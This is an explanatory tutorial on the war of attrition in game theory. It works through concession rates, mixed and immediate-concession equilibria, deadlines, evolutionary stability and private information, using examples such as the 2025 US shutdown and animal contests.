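# The war of attrition in repeated games: working out who gives way first

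## Recognising a war of attrition

A war of attrition is a standoff in which waiting harms every side, any side can end it by giving way, and each would rather another side did. The United States government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 fits this description. Democrats in the Senate wanted the funding bill to extend a set of health insurance tax credits, Republicans refused, and much of the federal government went without money for 43 days until one party gave way. PBS News' *Trump signs government funding bill ending record 43 day shutdown* attributes the end to a deal by eight senators who broke with the Democrats. According to More 104.9's *President Trump signs government funding bill ending shutdown*, they had concluded that Republicans would not give in.

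Time cited an estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, the legislature's non-partisan fiscal analyst, that the six-week wait would permanently reduce economic output by $11 billion. Other Democrats called the deal a capitulation, but CBS News reported that Democrats would get the promise of a vote on the tax credits in exchange for the eight's support. That promise matters to the analysis because a player who yields gives up the difference between the payoff from winning and the payoff from yielding, and any consolation for the loser reduces that difference.

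Game theorists describe such a standoff with a few numbers for each player. In the basic game, either of two players may *concede*, which means giving way first and leaving the better outcome to the other. Until one does, both *hold out*, and waiting reduces both players' payoffs. In *Wars of Attrition*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Levin (2004) writes W for a player's payoff when the other concedes and L for the payoff from conceding, and calls the difference, W − L, the *prize*.

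The *delay cost* is what a player loses per unit of time while nobody has conceded. In Levin's notation it is b + rL, where b is the out-of-pocket expense, r is the player's *discount rate* (the rate at which it marks down later payoffs), and L is the value to the player of settling now. The term rL is therefore the loss from not yet having the settlement. A union that could settle today on terms worth 1,000 to it, discounts at 0.1% a week, and spends 4 a week on strike pay has a delay cost of 4 + 1 = 5 a week. Dividing the prize by the delay cost gives the player's *strength*, which is roughly how long the player could hold out before its losses from waiting equalled the prize.

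Players A and B will serve as the example throughout. A's prize is 20 and B's is 10, conceding is worth nothing to either, and each loses 1 for every week that passes until one of them concedes. If B concedes after three weeks, A nets 17 and B loses 3. A's strength, the number of weeks of delay that would use up the prize, is 20, and B's is 10. Both players know all of this. B, the weaker player, may give way first, but nothing in the description guarantees it, because B would hold out against an A who was about to concede.

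### From animal displays to price wars

The game comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, wanted to explain how animals settle contests without serious injury. He used the term "tournaments" for contests decided by strength, as when two male deer lock antlers and push until the larger and healthier one wins. The paper is about "displays", in which physical contact settles nothing and the animal that carries on longer wins. The winner gains a value v, and both animals bear a cost that grows with the length of the display. This cost is the same for both, because the contest ends when the loser leaves. The paper describes the full game without using the name "war of attrition".

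The prize in a war of attrition is how much better off a contestant would be winning than losing. In Maynard Smith's example, two birds want a territory too small for both, and the loser will have to breed elsewhere, probably somewhere worse. The payoff for winning is therefore the difference in expected breeding success between the two places. By continuing to compete, each bird delays breeding and uses energy on its display. Anyone who counts the territory's full value as the prize will overstate how long the birds should be willing to fight. The same mistake is easy to make with a strike or a lawsuit.

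Nalebuff and Riley (1985) note that Maynard Smith's contestants value the prize equally and that the gains are public knowledge. Later work relaxed both assumptions, so that a contestant could, for instance, keep its hunger private. Economists meanwhile applied the game to bargaining and to price wars, where two firms lose money until one leaves the market. Bonatti's MIT course, *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, adds strikes, litigation, lobbying, military escalation and the fight between BSB and Sky over satellite television.

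### The basic concepts, in a two-round contest

Bonatti has a classroom version that is small enough to carry most of the vocabulary. Two teams, call them Red and Blue, want a single presentation slot worth $10. In each round both decide at the same moment whether to hold out or concede. If one team concedes, the other presents. If both concede, nobody does. If both hold out, each pays $5 and they play again. Suppose there are at most two rounds. The last one looks like this, with Red's payoff first in each cell:

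| | Blue holds out | Blue concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Red holds out** | −5, −5 | 10, 0 |
| **Red concedes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. "Red holds out, Blue concedes" is a Nash equilibrium because Blue would get −5 instead of 0 by resisting. "Blue holds out, Red concedes" is another. An equilibrium in which one player concedes at once because the other is sure to hold out is called an *immediate-concession equilibrium*.

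The round also has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each player uses a *mixed strategy*, a plan that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. Here, each player holds out with probability 2/3. If Blue does this, Red wins 10 a third of the time by holding out and loses 5 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. Conceding also gives zero, so Red is indifferent and therefore willing to randomise. The same is true of Blue if Red uses these probabilities.

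Each team in it concedes with probability 1/3 in each of the two rounds, if the contest gets that far. Only 4/9 of contests reach round two, so Red concedes there in about 15% of all contests. In continuous time, the equivalent is the *concession rate*, which statisticians call a hazard rate: the probability per unit of time that a player concedes, given that nobody has yet done so.

*Subgame perfection* is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium because it requires the plans to remain best responses from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches if everyone follows them. Suppose Blue concedes in round one, and both teams' plans say they would hold out in round two. Neither gains by deviating from the start, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because if they did reach round two, either team would rather concede than join a pointless fight. Applying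 the test means working backwards. As Bonatti puts it, "if we both know I'm going to win tomorrow, then I win today." If both teams expect Red to win round two, Blue would pay $5 in round one for nothing, so it concedes immediately.

*Discounting* means giving a later payoff less weight than the same payoff now. *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition* (Morgan, 2005) models two firms fighting to become a monopoly. Each pays 1 per period, and the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit due a period from now. Fighting for t periods then costs each firm δ(1 − δᵗ)/(1 − δ) in today's money. With δ = 0.9, ten periods cost about 5.9 instead of 10. Discounting shrinks distant gains in the same way, so it does not by itself make a player more stubborn.

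A *repeated game* is one in which the same players play a *stage game*, such as the table above, again and again, and can see what happened before. Players can therefore reward or punish each other for earlier moves. By the *folk theorem*, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if players are patient enough, as long as the stage game can generate it and each player gets more than the worst the others could impose. For example, two firms that would undercut each other in a single encounter can keep prices high for years because each fears that one cut would start a price war. The theorem allows so many outcomes that it is little help in predicting a concession, so it matters whether a standoff really is a repeated game or only looks like one.

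### Three conditions on the payoffs

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, give the general definition. They let payoffs vary with the date t in almost any fashion and then impose three restrictions. Write L(t) for a player's payoff from conceding first at date t, F(t) for the payoff if the other concedes first at t, and S(t) for the payoff if both concede at the same instant. For each player:

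1. **Prize:** F(t) > L(t). At every date, the other's concession is better than one's own.
2. **Tie:** F(t) > S(t). The other's concession is also better than conceding together.
3. **Delay:** L(t) falls as t rises. Conceding later is worse than conceding sooner.

Each player's best choice depends on what the other will do. A player who knew the other was about to concede would wait, but one who knew the other would never concede should concede immediately to save money.

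The contest between A and B meets the conditions for a war of attrition. For A, conceding after t weeks gives −t and winning then gives 20 − t, so winning is better by 20 at every date. For B, the difference is 10. If they would split the prize after conceding simultaneously, A would get 10 − t and B would get 5 − t, which is less than either would get by winning. The payoff from conceding, −t, falls every week.

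The definition leaves more open than it may seem to. Nothing requires F(t) to fall: the winner's payoff may grow with time, as it would for a firm waiting to take over an expanding market. The prize may be zero at the very first instant. Nor is there any restriction on what the players get if the clock runs out with nobody having conceded, so that the final payoff can stand for whatever game they would go on to play next. (It does affect which equilibria exist, which is the subject of the theorems in the same paper.)

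In practice, the condition that delay is costly needs the most checking, because people tend to assume it holds. Lawsuits are the standard case where this assumption can fail. Suppose a defendant must pay 1,000 on conceding, discounts at 0.2% a week, and pays lawyers 1.5 a week. In Levin's formula L is −1,000, so the delay cost is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Each week of litigation leaves the defendant better off, because postponing the payment is worth more than the lawyers cost. The defendant therefore has no reason to concede, however long the case lasts, and is not in a war of attrition, although the plaintiff may be. If the lawyers cost 3 a week instead, the delay cost would be positive.

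### Chicken and its neighbours

Most people learn about standoffs in game theory from two-by-two tables, which don't include time. To apply the conditions to such a table, suppose the players face it every period until one concedes, and that the concession permanently fixes the outcome. Conceding one period later replaces one period of the conceder's payoff with one period of deadlock. The delay condition therefore requires only that a player's payoff per period be higher from conceding alone than from both players holding out.

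The table below gives illustrative payoffs per period to one player in four symmetric games.

| Game | Only the other concedes | Both concede | Only this player concedes | Both hold out | War of attrition if concession lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No |

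Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. When the game is played once, the players choose whether to swerve but not when, because the crash comes immediately if neither does. If the crash is instead spread over many periods of smaller damage, the game becomes a war of attrition, with a prize of 4 − 2 = 2 for every period after the concession and a delay cost of 2 − 0 = 2 for every period before it.

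In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different shows. Holding out means going to one's own favourite. If both give in, each ends up alone at the show the other prefers, which is the worst result, whereas in Chicken mutual concession is a decent compromise. This difference, which textbooks emphasise, hardly matters for who gives way first, because the tie condition requires only that a tie be worse than winning and, as Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson observe, ties have probability zero in continuous time. Two firms that want a common technical standard, but each prefer their own, are playing this game as long as customers avoid a split market.

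The volunteer's dilemma concerns a job that benefits everyone and that one person can do alone. Here the job is worth 3 a period to each of two flatmates and costs 1 a period to whoever does it. All three conditions hold, but the prize is small because the winner only avoids the chore, while the delay cost is 2. Each flatmate would do the job if they were sure the other never would.

The prisoner's dilemma is not a war of attrition. Conceding here means cooperating while the other side does not, such as disarming alone in an arms race. This gives a payoff of 0, compared with 1 for continued deadlock, so the "delay cost" is −1 and a player certain that the other would never give way would carry on. Neither side wants to cut its losses by conceding, now or later. From outside, the arms race still looks exactly like a war of attrition, because each side wants the other to disarm and complains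 about the expense. Cooperation has to come from reciprocity in repeated play or from an agreement, because waiting for the other side to give way will not produce it.

### Whether the concession lasts

All of this assumed that a concession ends the game. In Bonatti's contest it does, since the slot goes to the other team and nobody plays again. A firm that shuts its factory and sells the machines has also conceded for good, and so has a bird that leaves to nest elsewhere. However many periods such a game may last, each player chooses only a date, or a lottery over dates, at which to concede if the other has not done so first.

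Two drivers who meet every morning at a one-lane bridge are playing a true repeated game. Whoever backs up on Monday can refuse on Tuesday, when the payoff table is the same as before. A plan has to specify what to do after every possible history, such as backing up if the other driver did so yesterday or refusing for a week after any refusal, so a single date can't summarise it. The folk theorem applies, and *turn-taking*, in which the drivers alternate in accepting the worse outcome, becomes possible.

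The prize is larger if the concession lasts. With the Chicken payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, winning a lasting concession is worth 2 in this period and every later one, for a total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. With a delay cost of 2 a period, the player's strength is 10 periods. If the concession binds for only one morning, the prize directly at stake is 2. A driver might still refuse to back up out of worry about what the other will expect tomorrow, but the value of refusing then comes from its effect on later play, which can't be calculated from the payoff table alone.

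To recognise a war of attrition, we need to know what the players will face in the period after one of them gives way. Physical facts or a contract sometimes settle this, but sometimes it depends only on expectations. If everyone treats a player who has backed down once as having done so permanently, the repeated game can behave like a war of attrition even though nothing formally prevents a reversal.

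Shutdowns fall between these cases. The eight senators could not take back their votes once the bill was law, so their concession held for that episode. But funding bills expire, and in 2026 a dispute over funding for a single department, Homeland Security, lasted 76 days, as CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown* reported. It is reasonable to model each episode as a choice of when to concede, within a longer game in which both parties remember who gave way last time.

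### Two games that look similar

Two rivals who each seem to be waiting for the other to move may be in a war of attrition, but they may also be in a *preemption game*, in which moving first pays. For example, two companies may be considering a growing town that will soon support one petrol station. The first to build gets the market and the other gets nothing. Both may delay, because building before the customers arrive loses money, yet neither wants the other to go first. The prize condition fails because a rival's move hurts the company still waiting, whereas in a war of attrition it would be the best outcome for that company. Advice to hold out a little longer is at least arguable in a war of attrition, but following it in a preemption game can mean losing the market.

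A situation can also start as a race to move first and become a war of attrition. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson describe a model of firms adopting a new technology. Early on, the payoff to adopting first is rising and exceeds the payoff to following, so each firm has reason to adopt before the others. Later, the payoff to adopting first falls below the payoff to following, and each remaining firm would prefer that another go first. The prize condition has to hold at every date, so checking it only at the start of the analysis is not enough.

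The other, more recent lookalike comes from *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026), which studies rivals who earn money by waiting. Its main case is two shops selling the same product. The wholesale price has risen, but both shops still hold stock bought at the old wholesale price and can sell it profitably at the old retail price. Each will have to raise its price eventually. Say the two together sell 100 units a week at a margin of 2, so each earns 100 a week while both wait. When one raises its price, every customer goes to the other, which now earns 200 a week and runs through its stock twice as fast. That shop also incurs a penalty for being last, through orders it cannot fill, emergency purchases, and customers who find empty shelves and do not return.

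The payoff from moving first at date t is the total of discounted earnings up to t. This total rises with t because the shops keep earning while they wait, which is the reverse of the delay condition. The shops eventually act because of the penalty, which also makes any predictable date unstable. If one shop plans to move before the other, it can gain by waiting slightly longer while remaining first. If both plan to move on the same date, each would gain by moving slightly earlier to escape the penalty. Stańczak and Struski find a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which neither shop moves for an initial period and each then moves at a random date before a final limit.

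That result depends on the strong assumption that each shop picks its date in advance and keeps to it even after seeing the other move. Stańczak and Struski defend this for pre-scheduled repricing and booked maintenance shutdowns, but acknowledge that the equilibrium may not hold if shops can replan freely. Free replanning seems the more natural case for an online shop that can change a price in seconds. But the classification does not depend on the assumption. Each shop gains 100 from a week of joint waiting, whereas A and B each lose 1.

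## Solving the game when both sides' payoffs are known

The game between A and B has infinitely many equilibria, even when both players know every prize and delay cost. These range from equilibria in which one player concedes immediately to ones in which both may fight for weeks.

### One player concedes at once

If B expects A never to concede, B loses 1 a week by holding out and wins nothing, so B should concede immediately. If A expects B to concede immediately, A loses nothing by planning to hold out for ever. This is an immediate-concession equilibrium, in which A gets 20 and B gets 0. The same argument works with the players swapped. If A expects B never to concede, A should concede immediately, even though A is the stronger player. B then gets 10 and A gets 0.

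The winner doesn't have to plan to stay literally for ever. According to Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, it is enough to plan to stay for as long as the loser's strength. If A planned to leave after six weeks, B would outlast A and net 4. If A planned to leave after ten, outlasting A would use up B's whole prize, so B might as well concede now. To make A concede, B needs a plan of at least 20 weeks. The weaker player therefore needs the longer threat, but the longer threat is no more expensive, because the winner stops paying when the loser leaves. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) connects the game's many equilibria to this feature: the winner's payoff depends on when the loser quits, and not on how long the winner was prepared to stay. (A company that had to build up inventory before a price war would be in a different position,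 since it would pay for its threat in advance.)

Levin calls these equilibria efficient, in the sense that neither player incurs any losses from fighting. However, the players' combined payoff is 20 if B concedes and only 10 if A does.

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player wouldn't carry out, and subgame perfection is meant to exclude such threats. Suppose A plans to hold out for 12 weeks and then concede. B's best response is still to concede at once, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if B doesn't concede and both are still holding out in week 11, B needs to wait only one more week to win 10, so B will wait. A can foresee this and would rather concede in week 11 than hold out for another week. The same reasoning then applies to earlier weeks, so A's threat to hold out for 12 weeks isn't credible.

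A's threat is credible if A always holds out and B concedes at the next opportunity whenever the contest is still going. If B fails to concede on Monday, A expects B to concede on Tuesday and so has a reason to stay. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson describe another way to support the same outcome. If B fails to concede at the start, both players switch to the mixed equilibrium derived below, in which B's expected gain is zero, so B has no reason to resist. Without a deadline, both methods can support an outcome in which either player concedes, so subgame perfection does not determine which one gives way.

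Nalebuff and Riley (1985) dispute this in a footnote to *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*. They say that the equilibrium in which one side never concedes and the other always does is not subgame perfect, because an aggressor who meets unexpected resistance no longer wants to carry out the threat. The disagreement is about what A should infer when B fails to concede. A should stay if it thinks B has slipped and is about to correct the mistake, but leave if it thinks B means to fight. The formal definition allows A to keep treating B's failures to concede as slips, however many there are, so Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson are right under that definition. But after six weeks without a concession, A would need a lot of confidence to keep expecting one tomorrow.

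### Deriving the concession rates

The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, so it can't have been the result of an equilibrium in which one side concedes at once. For a contest to last when both sides know the payoffs, each player must be willing either to wait or to concede, so the two options must be worth the same to that player.

Levin's derivation compares conceding now with waiting a little longer, here for player B over a very short time dt. Player i has concession rate λᵢ, delay cost cᵢ and prize vᵢ.

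1. Waiting costs B the amount c_B · dt.
2. A concedes during that time with probability λ_A · dt, which would give B the prize v_B. The expected gain from waiting is therefore λ_A · v_B · dt.
3. B is indifferent if the gain equals the cost, which requires λ_A = c_B / v_B.

The same steps for A give λ_B = c_A / v_A. Each player's concession rate therefore depends only on the other player's cost and prize, and equals 1 divided by the other player's strength.

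Past spending doesn't appear in the comparison either, because B has lost that money whether it stays or goes. Morgan uses this to warn against the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of fighting on because of what one has already spent.

Since λ is constant, concession times follow an *exponential distribution*. The probability that a player plans to concede by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average planned time is 1/λ. The distribution is memoryless, so a player who has held out for 30 weeks is exactly as likely to concede in the next week as one who has just started. Wang points out that this makes the mixed equilibrium subgame perfect. At every date the players face the same situation as at the beginning, so neither has any reason to revise its plan.

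If A were certain to quit in week 8, perhaps because its money would run out then, Levin argues that it would do better to quit immediately than to pay for eight weeks of fighting and still lose. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson rule out even a 10% chance that A quits at exactly week 8. B would never concede just before that moment, because waiting slightly longer would give it a 10% chance of the prize. A would then have no chance of winning in the run-up to week 8, so it should quit before that period begins rather than at its end. After the start, therefore, concessions have to be spread smoothly over time.

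When payoffs change over time, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson's general formula replaces the constant rate. At each date, a player's concession rate equals the speed at which the *other* player's payoff from conceding is falling, divided by the other player's prize. Take two ice-cream sellers on a beach too small for both, with a 20-week season. Each loses 1 a week while both stay, and a seller left alone makes 0.5 a week until the season ends. The prize after t weeks is 0.5 × (20 − t), so each seller's concession rate is 2/(20 − t). The rate is 0.10 a week at the start and 0.20 at week 10, and it grows without limit as the end of the season approaches.

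In many real contests the players decide only at intervals, such as once a round or once a board meeting. Let p be the probability that the other player concedes in a given period, and suppose a player pays c only if both stay. Staying then brings an expected gain of pV and an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Setting these equal gives

p = c / (V + c).

Morgan derives this with c = 1. For Bonatti's contest it gives 5/15, or one-third, as found earlier. If A and B decide once a week, A concedes with probability 1/11 and B with probability 1/21. If they decide daily, at a cost of 1/7 a day, A concedes with probability 1/71 each day, a rate of a little under 0.099 a week. This rate approaches the continuous rate of 0.10 as the periods get shorter.

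### What the fight costs

The first case is symmetric, with both prizes at 10 and both delay costs at 1 a week. Each player concedes at a rate of 0.10 a week, so the contest ends at a rate of 0.20 and lasts five weeks on average. Each player therefore spends 5 on average, and together they spend 10, the full value of the prize. Since each player wins 10 half the time, their average net gain is zero, the same as if they had never entered the contest.

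The length of contests varies widely around that average. About 18% end in the first week, and half end within three and a half weeks. But about 14% are still going after ten weeks, by which time each side has spent more than the prize is worth, so even the winner will make a loss. Neither side has made a mistake in such a contest, because at every point the chance that the other would soon concede was worth exactly the cost of waiting.

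(It's easy to be out by a factor of two here. Each player's *planned* waiting time averages ten weeks, but the contest ends at the shorter of the two plans, and the shorter one averages five.)

Making the fight more expensive doesn't help either player. Morgan suggests doubling the cost per period as an exercise. Here each player would then concede at a rate of 0.20 a week, and the contest would last two and a half weeks on average, at a total cost of 4 a week. The players would still spend an average of 10 between them and expect no net gain. If one player spends faster, hoping to make the other concede, the contest is shorter but the total cost is the same. If a player's prize and delay cost both double, its strength and both players' concession rates stay the same.

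### Why the stronger player loses more often

In the contest between A and B, A concedes at a rate of 1/10 = 0.10 a week and B at 1/20 = 0.05. A concedes first with probability 0.10/0.15 = 2/3, so A wins only one time in three even though its prize is twice as large. Levin finds the same odds for prizes of 5 and 10 and calls the result strange.

Wang explains that the weaker player loses a lot by waiting, relative to its prize, so it will stay in the contest only if it has a good chance of winning soon. It can win only if the stronger player concedes. The stronger player therefore has to concede faster, or the weaker one would not fight at all.

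A has no reason of its own to prefer a rate of 0.10 to any other, because every concession date gives it the same expected payoff of zero. The equilibrium requires 0.10 because that rate leaves B indifferent between waiting and conceding. If A conceded at 0.08, another week's waiting would bring B about 0.8 for a cost of 1, so B should concede at once. If A conceded at 0.12, B would gain about 1.2 for the same cost and should never concede, in which case A should concede at once. So if either player's rate is even slightly wrong, the other's best response is either to concede at once or never to concede, and nothing brings the pair back to the mixed equilibrium.

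Increasing A's prize makes the oddity worse. If the prize rises from 20 to 40, A's rate of conceding stays at 0.10 because B's payoffs haven't changed, while B's rate falls to 0.025. A now wins only one contest in five, the average contest lasts eight weeks instead of 6.7, and A's expected payoff is still zero. This requires B to become more stubborn when A becomes more motivated. It's hard to see why anyone would, which is a good reason to distrust the mixed equilibrium as a forecast when the players are visibly unequal.

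Levin suggests that it would be more realistic for the weaker player to drop out immediately. Theorists have looked for small changes to the game that would select that outcome, such as adding a slight chance that a player never quits. Myatt (2005) finds that after changes of this sort, the weaker player almost always leaves at once.

Despite the paradox, the players still waste as much on average as the prize is worth to the winner. The contest lasts 6.7 weeks on average and costs the two players a combined 13.3. The prize's average value to the winner is 20 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/3 = 13.3.

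### The equilibria in between

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson found all the equilibria of the two-player game. Besides the ones already described, there is a continuum of mixed equilibria that differ only at time zero, when one player may concede with any positive probability below 1. If that player doesn't concede then, both players concede at the rates derived above.

At most one player can concede at time zero with positive probability. If both did, either could gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other had conceded, since that player would have a positive probability of winning the prize while losing almost nothing by the delay.

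The table shows five points in the range for A and B.

| At time zero | A wins | Average length | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B concedes for certain | 100% | 0 weeks | 20 | 0 |
| B concedes with probability 1/2 | 67% | 3.3 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| Neither concedes | 33% | 6.7 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| A concedes with probability 1/2 | 17% | 3.3 weeks | 0 | 5 |
| A concedes for certain | 0% | 0 weeks | 0 | 10 |

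In every row, at least one player has an expected payoff of zero, because that player is willing to concede at the start, which gives a payoff of zero. Any expected gain for the other player comes entirely from the chance that the first concedes immediately.

In the three middle rows, any contest that continues past the first instant has the same concession rates, 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, so someone who arrives in week 3 can't tell from those rates which of the three equilibria the players are in. The paradox also remains, because even if B was very likely to concede at the start, it will win two times out of three if it didn't.

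### What happens if nobody ever concedes

So far the contest has had no deadline. With a deadline, the equilibria depend on the *terminal payoff*, which is what each player gets if neither has given way by then.

Suppose an arbitrator will step in after three weeks and award 5 to each player. Each player nets 2 by waiting, which is better than conceding now, so neither concedes. Theorists would hardly call this a fight, even though it would look like one until the arbitrator steps in.

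Now suppose the arbitrator arrives after 30 weeks and still awards each player 5. Early on, the cost of waiting for the arbitrator far exceeds the award, so both players may be willing to concede. After week 25, the remaining wait costs less than the award, so neither will concede. In one mixed equilibrium, both players concede at the usual rates until week 25 and then wait for the arbitrator, though only about 2% of contests reach week 25.

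If A's award rises from 5 to 6, A stops being willing to concede after week 24, but B is still willing until week 25. If the contest reaches week 24, B faces an opponent who is sure to stay and should concede at once. A knows this, so A won't concede in the weeks just before, which means B should concede in those weeks too. Repeating this argument back to the start, we find that B concedes immediately. This eliminates the mixed equilibria and the subgame perfect equilibrium in which A gives way.

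Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson give the general condition for contests with a deadline and a prize that doesn't shrink to nothing as the deadline approaches. A mixed equilibrium requires that the date when conceding becomes worse than waiting for the end be exactly the same for both players. They would expect this only where there is a special reason for the players to be identical, as in the biological models. In the example, a difference of 1 in an award 30 weeks away changed the whole solution, although players in the mixed equilibrium would have reached week 24 less than 3% of the time. Anyone who applies the mixed equilibrium to unequal players therefore relies heavily on there being no deadline.

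The beach example is an exception. As the season nears its end, the prize shrinks to zero and the concession rate grows without limit, so one seller is certain to have left before the last day. The terminal payoff is therefore never reached, and the mixed equilibria remain.

A deadline can also leave both players worse off than conceding. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson mention oil firms that lose their leases if they haven't drilled by a certain date. In continuous time, such a game has no mixed equilibrium. At ordinary concession rates, both firms would have some chance of still waiting at the end, but a firm that got that far would rather drill at the last moment than lose the lease. If the firms decide in separate periods, there is a mixed equilibrium. Bonatti's two-round contest had one, even though two stubborn teams would have ended it with nothing. The choice between continuous time and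 separate periods can therefore change the result, and it should match how the players really make decisions.

Chance events during the contest cause a similar problem. In *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021) let the players' payoffs during the fight vary randomly, as the profits of two firms in a declining market would. They consider equilibria in which each player's behaviour depends only on current conditions. If the players also get different payoffs from leaving, neither player randomises in any such equilibrium, however small the randomness in payoffs or the difference between the players. On this account, the long and costly fight arises only in a special case that real contests would almost never match.

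Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) argue in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* that this conclusion is too strong. The earlier argument rules out players who randomise smoothly over a range of market conditions, but players can also randomise at isolated points. In their example, two firms would get different amounts from selling their assets. The firm that would get less has some chance of leaving each time the market falls to a particular level. The other firm stays at that level but leaves for certain if the market falls to a second, lower level, which is set so that the first firm is indifferent between staying and leaving. Unequal players can therefore still fight, though they don't leave at the steady rates described above. Décamps and colleagues acknowledge that their result adds to the number of equilibria.

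### The evolutionary argument for the mixed equilibrium

Indifference gives a person little reason to randomise at exactly the right rate. Maynard Smith had a better reason, at least for animals. Natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more offspring, so we look for behaviour that a mutant can't displace. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, when almost everyone in a population uses it, any rare mutant strategy does worse than the residents. If a mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other, the strategy is still stable if residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

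Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each minute of display reduces an animal's payoff by 1. No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal waits three minutes, a mutant that waits slightly longer always wins. If every animal waits six minutes, each wins half its contests and averages 5 − 6 = −1, so a mutant that leaves at once does better because its payoff is 0.

The exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes is stable. Every waiting time earns zero against it, so mutants tie with residents and stability depends on the second part of the test. Take mutants that always wait five minutes. When two of them meet, each averages 5 − 5 = 0. A resident that meets one averages about 2.1, because it often leaves before losing much time, and when it outlasts the mutant it wins after only five minutes. For a prize v and a mutant that always waits m, Maynard Smith calculates the resident's advantage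 as 2v·e^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m. This is positive for every m, and never less than about a fifth of the prize. *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2018) reports that Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that no other strategy in this game is evolutionarily stable.

This argument holds even if no animal calculates or chooses at random. Each may have its own fixed waiting time, as long as those times follow the exponential distribution across the population. Every animal would be better off if displays were shorter, but a mutant that stayed a little longer could invade a population of quick quitters.

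Maynard Smith also asks whether an animal should reveal how long it means to stay. An honest signal of an early exit only encourages the opponent to outlast the signaller. If an animal can bluff without effort or risk, its signal is useless, because every animal would signal that it will stay for ever. Selection should therefore favour animals that display at the same intensity until they leave.

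The analysis so far assumes that the contestants can't be told apart. Suppose instead that every contest is between the owner of a territory and an intruder, that both can see which is which, and that each animal is equally often in either role. Animals that follow the rule "stay more than ten minutes as owner, leave at once as intruder" win half their contests without a fight and average 5 per contest. A mutant that ignores the roles and draws its waiting time from the exponential distribution wins 10 as owner, but as intruder it loses at least 2.6 on average against owners that follow the rule. Its overall average is below 3.7, so it can't spread.

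The ownership rule, however, spreads through a population of randomisers. Everyone earns zero against a randomiser, but the first few animals that follow the rule earn 5 whenever they meet each other. A visible difference between the animals therefore makes the mixed solution unstable, even if the difference doesn't affect anyone's prize or cost.

The opposite rule, under which owners leave and intruders stay, is just as stable once it is established. As an example of a convention, Maynard Smith cites an experiment by Kummer on hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes and then let in a second male that had been watching. The second male avoided conflict and left the female to the first. Kummer later swapped the roles of the same two males, with a different female, and the first arrival again kept her, so strength can't explain both results.

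In lecture notes, Geritz (2011) gives the general result that when contestants recognise a difference between their roles, however trivial, an evolutionarily stable strategy never involves randomising. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, likewise contrast symmetric contests, which are likely to produce mixed strategies, with asymmetric ones, where the difference usually settles the matter without escalation.

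The convention has its own weakness, however, because nothing in ordinary contests preserves the threat of a long fight. Nalebuff and Riley point out that against an opponent that always leaves at once, an animal prepared to stay for two minutes does just as well as one prepared to stay for twelve. If the threat drifts down to two minutes, an intruder can profit by staying for three. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, similarly conclude that such a convention is stable only if animals would do enough damage when they fight, even though those that follow the convention normally never fight. The threat probably stays long enough to deter intruders only if animals occasionally make mistakes or challenge the convention.

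The evolutionary argument does not support the mixed equilibrium for A and B, because they are visibly different. It would support that equilibrium for two players with the same prize and nothing else to distinguish them.

### What known payoffs can't settle

The game between A and B has equilibria for every probability of A winning, from zero to one. The payoffs do limit the outcome in other ways. Without a deadline, the contest can't last longer than 6.7 weeks on average, and at least one player must expect to gain nothing. But an analyst who names the likely loser has added an assumption about what the players expect of each other. Two analysts with the same figures for the prizes and costs could name different losers without either making a mistake in the algebra.

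The solution also leaves out uncertainty about the other side's payoffs, which can prolong real standoffs. A and B know each other's payoffs exactly, so delay can arise only because they randomise. A union rarely knows how much a strike is costing the employer, and it may hold out just to learn whether the employer can afford to continue.

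## Solving the game when each side's payoffs are private

Suppose A still has a prize of 20 and B a prize of 10, and each still loses 1 a week, but each now knows only that the other's prize lies between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. In the symmetric equilibrium, B concedes after a week and a half. A would have waited nearly eight weeks, so A wins. The stronger player now comes out ahead, and neither player has to randomise.

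Game theorists call a player's private characteristics its *type*, which in this game is its prize. B doesn't know A's type, so it has to consider what A would do with each prize A might have. A plan is therefore a rule that gives a concession time for every possible prize. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's rule is best for each of its types, given the other player's rule and the probabilities of the other player's types.

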